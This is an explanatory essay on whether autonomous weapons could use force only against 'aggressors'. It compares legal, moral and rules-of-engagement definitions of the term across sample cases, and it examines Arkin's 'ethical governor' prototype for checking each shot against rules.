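# Can an autonomous system be trusted to use force only against aggressors, and how would it define them?

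## Autonomous weapons and the rules on who may be attacked

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and applies force to targets without a human operator intervening. It usually does so by firing at a target or detonating beside it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades and have used them mainly against missiles, radars and ships. They are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) and loosening the constraints on where the weapons operate and what they target. One proposed safeguard is to have the weapon use force only against aggressors, roughly those who have wrongly started using force or are wrongly using it now.

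People sometimes describe a system that uses force only against aggressors as "limiting itself to non-aggressive targets", which literally means the opposite. The rule has moral appeal because most people think an attacker gives up some of the protection that a bystander keeps. But "aggressor" has at least four meanings, and a machine can identify an aggressor in any of these senses only from its sensor data and the instructions people give it.

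### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has done the detailed work. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition if a human has set the parameters of the target, or if its users employ it only to injure people or wreck objects. The group kept the option of excluding certain types of system later.

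According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the group's chair put the verb "identify" back into the text and added the clause about parameters to address fears that the verb would narrow the definition. Presumably, the fear was that if a person had already described the target, a government could argue that the person had identified it and that the weapon was therefore not autonomous. With the clause, a weapon whose commander has told it to attack "aggressors only" still counts as autonomous, because the weapon picks out the individuals.

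The group revised the wording before it adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote a version that refers to systems "capable of" engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. The chair gave his understanding of the new text on the day the report was adopted, and his remarks are in an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had declined proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the definition by describing a weapon as purely defensive. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as one particular enemy formation, from a class of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon falls under the definition only if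 the system chooses from a class, as it would if it were set to attack "aggressors".

None of this requires AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, works with a very similar definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* lists several kinds of weapon already in service that meet it or have modes that do:

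- mines;
- close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against incoming missiles;
- active protection systems, which do a similar job for armoured vehicles;
- some loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive on it.

A new drone that uses image-recognition software to pick out a tank and attack it is also an autonomous weapon. A drone doesn't qualify if a pilot chooses each target by remote control, or if navigation is its only autonomous function.

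Lundgren and Wood think this breadth is a defect. They argue that the usual definition, read strictly, includes combat dogs and could extend to a chatbot that selects foreign readers and sends them propaganda. They propose a basic definition limited to machines, to which lawyers and engineers would add terms for the system at hand. Their complaint bears on trust because the term "autonomous weapon" covers both a ship's gun that fires at supersonic objects over open sea and a drone that hunts people in a town, and there is no reason to expect that both could observe the same limit equally well.

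Experience so far comes mostly from the easy end of that range. The ICRC reports that militaries typically aim autonomous weapons at objects that are military by nature, generally where civilians are absent, and that a human supervises almost all of the weapons in real time. Mines are a standing exception to this pattern. Many of the weapons are stationary. Operators hardly ever have to identify the aggressor under these conditions, so a good record there is weak evidence about how a weapon would perform if it had to do so itself.

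### How a target profile works

*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises the development and use of weapons, explains how autonomous weapons change what a commander decides. With an ordinary artillery shell, the commander decides where and when force will land, because he believes the target is there. With an autonomous weapon, he decides what kind of target to strike, using a target profile that he supplies or accepts from the manufacturer. The profile is the set of sensor conditions under which the weapon applies force. The weapon then operates in an area for a period of time, and the commander does not know in advance exactly when or where it will strike.

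Before launching a weapon that homes on radar emissions, for example, the crew load a description of the signals a certain enemy radar sends out, including their frequency, the length of each pulse and the gap between pulses. In flight, a receiver picks up radio energy and a processor compares each signal with the stored description. If a signal matches, and the weapon is within the area and hours the crew have set, the guidance system steers towards the source and the warhead goes off. If no signal matches, the weapon does not attack.

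The weapon never tests for guilt or motive. A radar gives off the same pulses whether its operators are invading a neighbour or guarding their own coast, so if both armies bought the same model, both armies' radars fit the profile. Moyes expected that future profiles might use earlier sensor data or model some of the surrounding context, and a designer could add the direction in which a vehicle is moving or the side of a border it is on. These additions are still measurements, so a weapon can be made to respond to aggression only if its designers find measurable signs that reliably accompany it.

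The signs a weapon detects never match its intended targets perfectly. Moyes gives the example of pressure mines. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off under a weight of more than about 10 kg, so a child or a goat can set it off as well as an enemy soldier. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kg, so fewer unintended things will set it off, though a farmer's tractor still will. Designers can reduce false positives (people or objects that the weapon wrongly classes as targets) by narrowing the profile, but a very narrow profile will miss real targets whose signals differ a little from the description. If they keep the profile crude, the commander has to compensate by controlling where the weapon operates. A munition that homes on the heat of vehicle engines may be tolerable in an empty desert but would be a disaster on a road full of refugees.

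### Two bodies of law

In everyday talk about aggressors, people mix two bodies of law that lawyers keep strictly separate. One governs when a state may use force at all, and its main source is the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The Charter recognises two exceptions, for self-defence against an armed attack and for action that the Security Council authorises. Whether a state may lawfully use force therefore depends heavily on who started the fighting.

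The other body of law governs how the parties use force once fighting has begun. Lawyers call it international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, and its best-known treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. It binds both sides equally, regardless of whose cause is just. A soldier in an invading army commits no war crime merely by shooting at the defenders' soldiers, and the defenders may not shoot an invader who has surrendered.

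A lawful target, meaning a person or object that the law of armed conflict allows a force to attack, is not the same as an aggressor. A conscript defending his village against an illegal invasion is a lawful target, though he has done nothing wrong. A civilian politician in the invading country who campaigned for the invasion but takes no part in the fighting may bear much of the blame, yet the law forbids soldiers to attack her. A weapon that attacked only aggressors would have to treat these two people in the opposite way from one that followed the law of armed conflict.

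That law places three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

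These duties fall on people. The GGE on LAWS agreed, provisionally, that humanitarian law binds states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Strictly speaking, a weapon can't obey or break the law, so the practical question is whether a commander who activates it can rely on it to strike only what he may lawfully strike.

Armed forces also follow rules of engagement, which are orders or guidance from governments and senior commanders on when, where and how they may use force. In the United States the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publishes standing rules for all the services, and for a NATO operation the alliance's governing council approves them. The rules may be stricter than the law but never looser. For example, a patrol on a ceasefire line may have orders to hold its fire unless someone attacks it, even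 where the law of armed conflict would let it shoot first. Such an order comes much closer to "aggressors only" than the law of armed conflict does, and it has the advantage of being written down for people who must act on it in seconds. Governments are already working out how such rules should apply to autonomous weapons. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, gives them invented battlefield cases on which to test existing rules of engagement or develop new ones.

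### Defining a limit, recognising its object and keeping to it

Whether a machine could use force only against aggressors depends on three questions, and arguments about it often go wrong by answering one and claiming to have answered the rest. The question of definition is whether anyone can say who counts as an aggressor precisely enough that two careful people would sort the same cases in the same way. The question of recognition is whether sensors and software can pick out aggressors in smoke, in crowds, and against an enemy who is trying to fool them. The question of compliance is whether the system will hold its fire once it has correctly classed someone as a person to spare.

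An anti-personnel mine can work exactly as designed and still kill a child. Its makers can define its intended targets, enemy soldiers, well enough, but the mine detects only weight, so it is very bad at telling them from other people. It keeps almost perfectly to the limit its makers built in, because a spring does not drift from its setting or find a way round it.

A camera with a trained image classifier can recognise far more than a spring can, but once a system can adjust its own behaviour, its users can no longer take its compliance for granted. The expert group's 2025 draft advises states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly alter its mission parameters without human intervention, and it names real-time machine learning as one way that could happen. Lundgren and Wood go further and doubt that a weapon which learns in the field could pass the testing that armed forces require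 before deployment. Better cameras would not remove that doubt, and no sensor can settle what people mean by "aggressor".

Some roboticists hold that engineers can write the laws of war and the rules of engagement into a weapon, which might then follow them more consistently than frightened or angry soldiers do. The ICRC (2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to confine the others to objects that are military by nature. Others would let a machine use force only in self-defence, against an attack already under way. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that Russia sees no convincing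 argument for new restrictions, while Austria's delegate asked for negotiations on a protocol, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The disagreement about treaties stems from one about who should hold the machine to its limit. Self-restraint is a limit that a system observes because of its design or training, with nobody enforcing it at the time. An outside mandate is a limit that someone other than the system and its maker sets and enforces, for example through a military directive, a law or a treaty. No such treaty yet exists for autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the CCW's member states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, without agreeing that it would be binding.

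## Four meanings of "aggressor"

A weapon ordered to attack only aggressors needs some way to identify them. Its designer could borrow an answer from one of four groups. Diplomats ask which state wrongly attacked another. Philosophers ask which people have lost their moral claim not to be killed. Humanitarian lawyers ask whom a soldier may attack once a war is on, and the officers who draft rules of engagement ask who is attacking their forces or is about to. Each answer suits the purpose it was developed for, and each picks out a different set of people.

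### The state that wrongly attacks

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), usually known as Resolution 3314, defines aggression as armed force by one state against another's sovereignty, territory or political independence, or in any other way that breaks the UN Charter. Article 3 lists acts that qualify, with or without a declaration of war:

- invading or attacking another state's territory, occupying it, or annexing it by force;
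- bombarding it;
- blockading its ports or coasts;
- attacking its armed forces or its fleets;
- using troops stationed there by agreement in ways the agreement rules out, or keeping them there after it ends;
- lending one's own territory to another state for an attack on a third;
- sending armed bands or mercenaries to do something of similar gravity.

Many of the listed acts are visible from a satellite, but the articles around the list make it hard for a machine to use. Under Article 2, the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter is only prima facie evidence of aggression, which stands unless rebutted. The Security Council may decide that a finding of aggression is unjustified because of other circumstances or a lack of gravity. Article 4 lets the Council add acts to the list, and Article 6 leaves the Charter's rules on lawful force unchanged. The test is also partly circular,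 because a first shot counts only if it broke the Charter. Someone therefore has to decide whether the shot was lawful before a record of who fired first is useful.

Wilmshurst, in *Definition of Aggression*, an introductory note to the resolution, recounts that in 1950 the Soviet Union proposed a simpler, almost mechanical rule, under which the attacker would be whichever state first committed one of a list of acts. Governments then needed four special committees and 24 years to agree on a text, and under that text committing a listed act first does not automatically make a state the aggressor. The Cold War explains part of the delay, but some governments also feared that any list would be incomplete and therefore misleading. In 1951 the rapporteur who studied the question for the UN's International Law Commission concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition".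 Some delegates worried that even under the final list, a coastal state protecting its fish stocks might count as attacking a "marine fleet", so the drafters added a note to reassure them.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes the same acts a crime for which a person can go to prison. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reproduces the relevant provision, Article 8 bis, which the court's member states adopted in 2010. The article repeats the resolution's list and adds two conditions. The act must be a "manifest violation" of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale, and the accused must effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. A private who crosses the border with an invading army therefore can't commit the crime of aggression. Read literally, a rule that a weapon may attack only people guilty of aggression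 would exclude nearly the whole invading army and leave only the state's political and military leaders as targets.

Lawyers disagree most about states that strike first and say they were defending themselves. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out rules that a group of international experts drew up. Under these rules, a state may act once its attacker has begun something that will end in harm, such as launching a missile, even before the missile lands. It may not act against a distant threat based only on the other side's presumed aims and weapons. Many states accept a right to strike first when an attack has not begun but looks imminent, though they disagree about what "imminent" means.

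Suppose a state fuels its missiles and moves the launch crews into position, and its neighbour bombs the launchers that night. Germany's published position, which Graham quotes, is that striking a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack is not lawful self-defence. On that view, the neighbour is the aggressor. Australia's attorney-general argued in 2017 that a state may strike when its enemy is clearly committed to attacking and it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. By that standard, the neighbour may well be the victim. Lawyers who agreed on the facts could therefore still name different aggressors. Usually they would disagree on the facts too, because much of the evidence would be intelligence reports that have to be interpreted. A state that misreads them may itself be accused of using unlawful force.

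Political and judicial bodies decide whether aggression has occurred, and they tend to decide late or avoid the question. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council's resolution did not use the word "aggression", as the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law points out, although invasion comes first on the 1974 list. The General Assembly also left the word out of its 2014 resolution on Crimea, then applied it to Russia in 2022. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled in December 2005 on a war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that had begun in 1998. It rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence because the evidence didn't show that the Congolese government was behind the armed groups attacking Uganda. At the ICC, a prosecutor who wants to investigate aggression without a referral from the Security Council must first check whether the Council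 has found an act of aggression. If the Council makes no finding within six months, the prosecutor needs permission from the judges.

A weapon that has to act in seconds can't wait for any of these bodies to decide who the aggressor is. In practice, its operators would decide beforehand, and they would name their enemy. Russia justified its 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly as a way of preventing genocide, so a Russian unit could have programmed a drone to attack only "aggressors" and defined them as Ukrainians.

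### The person who is morally liable

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the soldiers of an aggressor state are mostly not aggressors themselves. In his view, the guilt for an unjust war belongs to the political leaders who take their country into it. The soldiers on both sides are often conscripts who have heard only their own government's account of the dispute and couldn't have stopped the war anyway. Because each side's soldiers threaten the other's, each may kill the other, and neither does wrong merely by fighting. Philosophers call this the moral equality of soldiers. If Walzer is right, the word "aggressor" applies to governments, not to the soldiers who fight for them.

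Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), rejects this equality by starting from ordinary self-defence. Suppose a robber comes into a bank shooting and a guard draws her gun to stop him. She now threatens his life, but he gains no right to shoot her, because she is only trying to stop the wrong he is doing. So people don't lose their protection from attack merely by posing a threat. On McMahan's account they lose it, and become "liable" to defensive killing, when they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. A soldier resisting an unjust invasion is not responsible for any such threat, so he keeps his full right to live and an invader who kills him violates it. The soldier wrongs nobody by shooting the invader, provided the shot is necessary and proportionate.

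Many invading soldiers believe what their government tells them, and many would go to prison if they refused to serve. McMahan accepts that these excuses reduce a soldier's blame, often by a great deal, but he thinks they seldom remove all responsibility, and liability requires only responsibility. Critics respond that if a small share of responsibility is enough, the voters, taxpayers and newspaper editors who helped the war along seem liable as well. He answers that most civilians contribute so little to the threat that killing them would be disproportionate. This may well be true, but it makes the test depend on how much someone contributed rather than who he is, and commanders have no way of measuring contribution. McMahan doesn't want armies to apply his theory directly. Because nearly all soldiers believe their cause is just, he accepts that the law should, at least for now, treat both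 sides' soldiers alike.

The hard case for this view is the innocent threat. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined that you are at the bottom of a well and somebody has thrown a man down it. His body will crush you unless you destroy it with a ray gun as he falls. The man has done nothing. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may kill him anyway, because he will otherwise kill you and you have a right not to be killed by him. McMahan denies that the falling man is liable, because he is not responsible for the threat he poses. If killing him is ever permissible, it can't be because he has forfeited his right to live.

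The same problem can arise at a checkpoint. A lorry drives up with a bomb under its load. The driver may be a willing bomber, he may be unaware of the bomb because a militia hid it overnight, or he may know about it and be driving because the militia has his children. The lorry's speed, heading, weight and chemical traces are the same in all three cases. By McMahan's test, the willing bomber is liable and the deceived driver is not, but philosophers would disagree about the coerced father. A machine that fired in all three cases would be responding to danger rather than liability. To spare the deceived driver, it would need evidence that he didn't know about the bomb.

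The moral definition also has a consequence that few armies would accept. If McMahan is right, an invading army's weapon should almost never fire at the soldiers resisting the invasion, because they are not liable to attack. Invading armies most need this limit, but they are also the least likely to believe that it applies to them.

### The lawful target

The law of armed conflict defines lawful targets by status and conduct, not blame. Members of the armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains, are lawful targets because of their status. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) describes a combatant's loss of protection as continuous, so he remains a lawful target even when he puts his rifle down to eat. The loss of protection ends when he leaves the forces or is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds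 or sickness.

Civilians lose their protection only through what they do, and only for as long as they do it. The treaties call this taking a direct part in hostilities, and none of them defines the phrase. Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC held five meetings with legal experts and then proposed three tests, all of which an act has to meet:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects.
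- Direct causation: the harm follows from the act in one causal step, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

The experts considered a civilian woman who kept looking into a building where troops had taken cover so that she could show the attackers where they were. They thought her status depended on how important her information was to the attack. The ICRC says that someone who clears the enemy's mines reaches the threshold of harm, although he may not hurt anybody. A villager who refuses to act as a lookout does not reach it, whatever his motives. A worker in a shell factory fails the causation test because she only builds up her side's capacity to do harm. Under the nexus test, a civilian who uses proportionate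 force to fight off soldiers unlawfully attacking her family keeps her protection. A target profile based on weapons would misclassify some of these people, because the civilian defending her family may well be firing a rifle, while the woman watching the troops was unarmed.

The time limits are also awkward. The act includes preparing for it and travelling there and back. Afterwards the civilian regains full protection from attack, though a court may still try her for what she did. Fighters who belong to an organised armed group lose protection for as long as their continuous function is to fight. The ICRC considered whether a civilian who repeatedly takes part should also be a target between times, and decided against it. It argued that forces in the field could not reliably establish that someone doing nothing hostile today had fought repeatedly before and meant to do so again, and that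 attacks based on such guesses would kill the wrong people. The ICRC wants attackers to presume that a person is protected when there is doubt.

These tests do not bind states, and the ICRC itself describes them as its own reading of the law. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, an article about the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, Krebsbach (2017) argues that the tests give humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and define direct participation too narrowly. Two allied armies could therefore both limit their weapons to lawful targets and still disagree about whether the woman at the window is one.

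The law also treats both sides equally in its definition of "attack". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines the word as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so a soldier shooting from his own bedroom window at the troops invading his street is carrying out an attack. *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a training manual by officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, includes a model eleven-step checklist for commanders about to strike a target. The steps cover the commander's authority, the target's contribution to enemy action, the expected harm to civilians and whether to give a warning, but none requires the commander to identify the aggressor.

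Many people find this hard to accept. Combs (2024), in *Holding Aggressors Responsible for International Crimes*, calls the principle "equal application" and illustrates it with the war in Ukraine. Most observers would judge a Ukrainian soldier who killed a Russian prisoner less harshly than a Russian soldier who killed Ukrainian civilians, because the Ukrainian was defending his country against an invasion. Legally, both killings are war crimes. Philosophers have attacked the principle on much the same grounds as McMahan, and Combs finds their case extremely persuasive as moral theory. Lawyers keep the principle for a practical reason. An army treats captured enemies decently partly because it expects the same for its own people. If defenders had looser rules than aggressors, armies could no longer expect this, and since both sides usually claim to be defending, both would follow the looser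 rules.

Combs proposes a compromise in which the rules stay the same for everyone, but prosecutors pursue aggressors' crimes more often than defenders'. She reviewed every situation that had reached trial at the ICC and concluded that prosecutors had probably already been considering who started the fighting, without saying so. Some of the wars she examined, including those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, had such shifting alliances that it was hard to say who had started them. Combs isn't writing about weapons, but her approach is attractive for them because prosecutors would decide who the aggressor was after the battle, when they have years to do so and can decline if the evidence is too poor.

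### The hostile act and hostile intent

Outside armed conflict, and often within it, soldiers ask a narrower question, which is whether a person is attacking them or about to. Cole and colleagues define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against a nation, its forces, or people and property those forces have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent hostile act. Either one gives a unit the right to use force in self-defence, but only if peaceful ways of stopping the attack have failed, are unavailable or look insufficient. The unit should give a warning if there is time, and it may normally use force only while the hostile act or intent continues.

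This meaning is the closest of the four to what most people have in mind when they ask for a machine that fights only aggressors. It concerns present behaviour, so nobody has to rule on the causes of the war. But it has no moral content. People who fire on the troops invading them are committing a hostile act, so under this definition the invaders may shoot back.

Use of the two terms also varies. Cole and colleagues warn that some nations use them for carrying out a mission rather than for self-defence, and that some allow commanders to restrict a soldier's right to defend himself while others don't. The ICRC uses "hostile act" for anything that counts as direct participation in hostilities, including tapping the telephones of the enemy's high command. If an engineer took the phrase from Cole and colleagues and the examples from the ICRC, the resulting weapon would treat wiretapping as grounds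 for using force in self-defence.

A hostile act is often easy to detect, because a shell or missile in flight has a track. Hostile intent is harder. According to Cole and colleagues, it requires both the capability to attack and the intention to do so. They give seven examples of conduct that may show it, depending on the circumstances. Sensors could measure some of them much better than others:

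- Aiming or directing weapons. A camera can follow a tank's turret or a ship's gun as it turns. With a rifle in a crowd, it is much harder to tell aiming from carrying.
- Adopting an attack profile. Radar can measure course, speed and height well, and software can compare the track with stored patterns. Innocent aircraft also descend and turn.
- Closing within weapon release range. Distance is an easy measurement, but the range that matters depends on what weapon the other side is carrying, so the system has to identify the craft first.
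- Illuminating with radar or a laser designator. A receiver can detect the beam and often match it to a known type of equipment. This is probably the cleanest reading on the list.
- Passing targeting information. A receiver can pick up the transmission, but if the message is encrypted it can't show whether the sender is giving coordinates or talking to his wife.
- Laying naval mines or preparing to lay them. Cameras and sonar may detect objects going over the side. Preparation might look like any other work on deck.
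- Failing to respond to warnings and similar measures. Silence is easy to record, but the reason for it is not. The crew may be hostile, or they may have a broken radio or be listening on another frequency.

These measurements concern capability or behaviour, and somebody still has to infer the intention. Cole and colleagues say that no checklist of indicators can settle the matter. Their standard is a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time, including intelligence and the political situation. A captain who knows that the two governments signed a truce that morning will interpret an approaching boat differently from one who knows that the talks have failed, even if the radar picture is identical.

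Automation on both sides creates a further problem. The handbook suggests ways for a force to test another's intentions, including changing course, firing warning shots and illuminating the other party with fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons. But radar illumination is also on the list of signs of hostile intent. A human captain may recognise the beam as a challenge. If two ships each carried a system that treated the beam as grounds for firing, one ship's attempt to test the other's intentions could start a fight.

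### Four cases under the four definitions

The differences are easiest to see if one applies all four definitions to the same cases. Suppose one state has illegally invaded another, and consider these four targets:

- a conscript in the invading army, asleep in his barracks, with the defenders' weapon overhead;
- a soldier of the invaded country who is firing at the invaders, and who faces the invaders' weapon;
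- a civilian of the invaded country who is laying a mine on a road the invading army uses, and who also faces the invaders' weapon;
- a neutral country's airliner that has strayed off course towards a warship and isn't answering the radio.

"Attack" in the table means that the definition would permit force, leaving aside the separate duties of proportionality and precaution. The moral liability column follows McMahan because Walzer would not classify individual soldiers by the justice of their cause.

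| Case | State that wrongly attacks | Morally liable person | Lawful target | Hostile act or intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping conscript of the invading army | Attack, if the label passes from a state to its soldiers | Disputed: depends on his responsibility and on whether killing him is necessary | Attack | Spare |
| Defender firing at invaders | Spare | Spare | Attack | Attack |
| Civilian laying a mine | Spare | Spare, unless the mine wrongly endangers other people | Attack, while the act lasts | Attack, if the threat counts as imminent |
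| Airliner off course towards a warship | Spare | Spare | Spare | Attack, if the signs support a reasonable belief that it is about to strike |

The sleeping conscript is the clearest case of conflict between the law and the ordinary meaning of "aggressor". He isn't attacking anyone, so a weapon that fired only in response to hostile acts would spare him. He is still a lawful target, because sleep doesn't put a soldier hors de combat. In McMahan's view, his liability to attack depends on how he came to be fighting. A volunteer who believed in conquest is more liable than a boy conscripted from his village last month, but a thermal camera can't distinguish between them.

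The definitions split the opposite way on the defender. He is the victim of aggression by any ordinary standard, and both definitions that depend on right and wrong protect him. The definition by hostile act, which sounded like "aggressors only", counts his self-defense as a hostile act and so permits the invaders' machine to kill him.

The civilian who lays a mine to blow up military vehicles should pass all three of the ICRC's tests, since the harm needs no further decision by anyone on her side. If she had laid it to stop cattle thieves, the act would fail the test of belligerent nexus, although an overhead camera would record the same actions. Her status also changes with time. Once she is home, she is a protected civilian again, even though the mine is still under the road. Whether she shows hostile intent depends on how broadly one interprets "imminent", as the mine could go off in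 an hour or in several months. Cole and colleagues' list of indicators mentions only naval mines, so a programmer who copied it word for word would have no indicator that covers hers.

The airliner is the case that should worry a designer most. Nobody aboard has done anything wrong or intends to, and under three of the definitions none of them would be a target. But the plane may match several signs of hostile intent, since it is approaching, perhaps descending, and silent on the radio. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which that rule, which people tend to think of as purely defensive, would lead the weapon to kill people who are neither fighting nor helping anyone fight. The crew of a US cruiser made this mistake in 1988 and shot down a real airliner.

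A weapon that fired only at targets that met all four definitions would spare everyone in the table. It would still attack a willing volunteer in the invading army who was advancing and shooting, which is roughly what most people picture when they call for a machine that fights only aggressors. But it would be of little use to an army, which needs to strike headquarters, supply columns and sleeping battalions. A weapon that fired at targets that met any one of the definitions could attack all four cases, including the airliner, even if its sensors and the accuracy of its software were the same.

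Armed forces already switch between definitions of an aggressor. In peacetime, as Cole and colleagues describe it, a force mostly waits for a hostile act or hostile intent unless a higher authority has approved something more. In an armed conflict, its commanders may also get authority to attack members of the enemy's forces because of their membership alone, so a conscript who was not a lawful target in peacetime can become one while asleep. A country's political leaders generally decide, on legal advice, whether the situation counts as an armed conflict. If their weapons are autonomous, that decision also determines which definition the machine applies.

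## Writing the rules of engagement into the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that machines may one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and he gave his reasons in a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017). In 2009 he and his colleagues built a prototype, the "ethical governor", which checks each shot against a set of rules before a weapon fires. Its design shows where a word like "aggressor" would have to enter the software and who would have to put it there.

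### Why a machine might hold its fire

Arkin's best argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint sees a car approaching without slowing down. The driver may be a bomber or may have missed the sign. If the soldier waits and the driver is a bomber, the soldier dies, so he may well shoot. A robot can let the car come right up to the barrier, and if there is a bomb, the army loses a robot. Arkin therefore expects that machines could act more conservatively than soldiers when it is unclear whether someone is a target. They could also drive closer for a better look, a risk few officers would ask a soldier to take.

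This advantage depends on what the robot is guarding. If a barracks is behind it, waiting endangers the people inside, and their commander will want the robot to fire early. An army with only a few expensive robots may also be reluctant to sacrifice them.

Arkin also argues that fear, anger and frustration cloud soldiers' judgement but would not affect a machine. Under stress, people tend to fit new information into the story they already believe, which psychologists call scenario fulfilment. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's instruments showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. A program that read the altitude directly would not have made that mistake, but it might still have fired because of the plane's course and radio silence.

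His remaining reasons are that robots may have better sensors than human eyes, could combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and could report crimes by the soldiers they work alongside, which might deter some of those crimes. He presents these as things machines may be able to do in future, and the chapter has no measurements comparing robots with soldiers. Doing better than soldiers is also a lower standard than using force only against aggressors. A robot that killed half as many bystanders as soldiers do would support Arkin's case, but it would still kill people who had attacked nobody.

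### How the governor checks a shot

The name "governor" comes from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to stop them running too fast. In Arkin's design, a program called the controller runs the robot and proposes targets. Every command to fire must pass through the governor before it reaches the weapon. The governor can block a shot or change the weapon and the release point, but it does not propose targets.

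People load the governor with rules before a mission. Each rule is marked as a prohibition or an obligation and carries a note of its origin, a description in plain English, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula for the software to evaluate. Rules from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, which nobody can change without a special "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement for the particular mission go into a short-term store. The governor then handles each proposed shot as follows:

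1. The controller proposes an action, such as bombing a group of vehicles.
2. The perception system gives each object a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a number for how certain it is. Planners have set a minimum certainty for each class before the mission. If the number falls short, the object is not eligible for attack, and the robot can manoeuvre to get a better view.
3. The governor combines this with maps, mission boundaries and outside intelligence to produce statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
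4. It compares the statements with every active prohibition. If even one prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot and reports which one it was.
5. It looks for an obligation. Unless at least one active rule requires force against this target, it blocks the shot.
6. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm to civilians and buildings. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.

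Step 5 makes the governor stricter than the law. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter whom no rule protects, but is seldom obliged to. The governor fires only when a rule obliges it to, so it holds fire in any situation the planners forgot to provide for. As Arkin explained to UNODA, the obligation has to come from a human commander. A commander could implement "aggressors only" by loading a single obligation, to use force against aggressors, and leaving out all the others.

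The order of the steps also resolves a common kind of conflict between rules. If one rule requires the robot to attack convoys and another forbids it from damaging hospitals, the prohibition takes priority. Arkin lists conflicts between abstract rules among the main difficulties of programming ethics into machines, and a fixed order of priority is a sensible way to handle this kind.

For step 6, planners rate the target's military necessity from 1 to 5. The governor permits no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin and his colleagues made up these limits for the demonstration, and an army would have to choose its own.

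### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tried the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The drone had permission to attack in two kill zones. The team set its controller to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the controller ordered an attack. The governor's data included three statements: the target was within the kill zone, the perception system had identified it, and it was near a cultural landmark, because the software counted the cemetery as one. An active prohibition covered any identified target near a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the shot, sent the reason to the planning software, and let the drone continue its mission.

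Many people would approve of this result, but the governor reached it because the soldiers were near a cultural landmark, not because they were at a funeral. None of the rules the team described for the scenario mentions mourners. If the soldiers had buried their dead in an open field, the landmark rule would not have protected them. The formula also forbids attacks on anyone near cultural property, whereas the law behind it forbids attacks on the property itself. This change made the drone more cautious, but a programmer made it, and someone also had to decide how close counts as "near".

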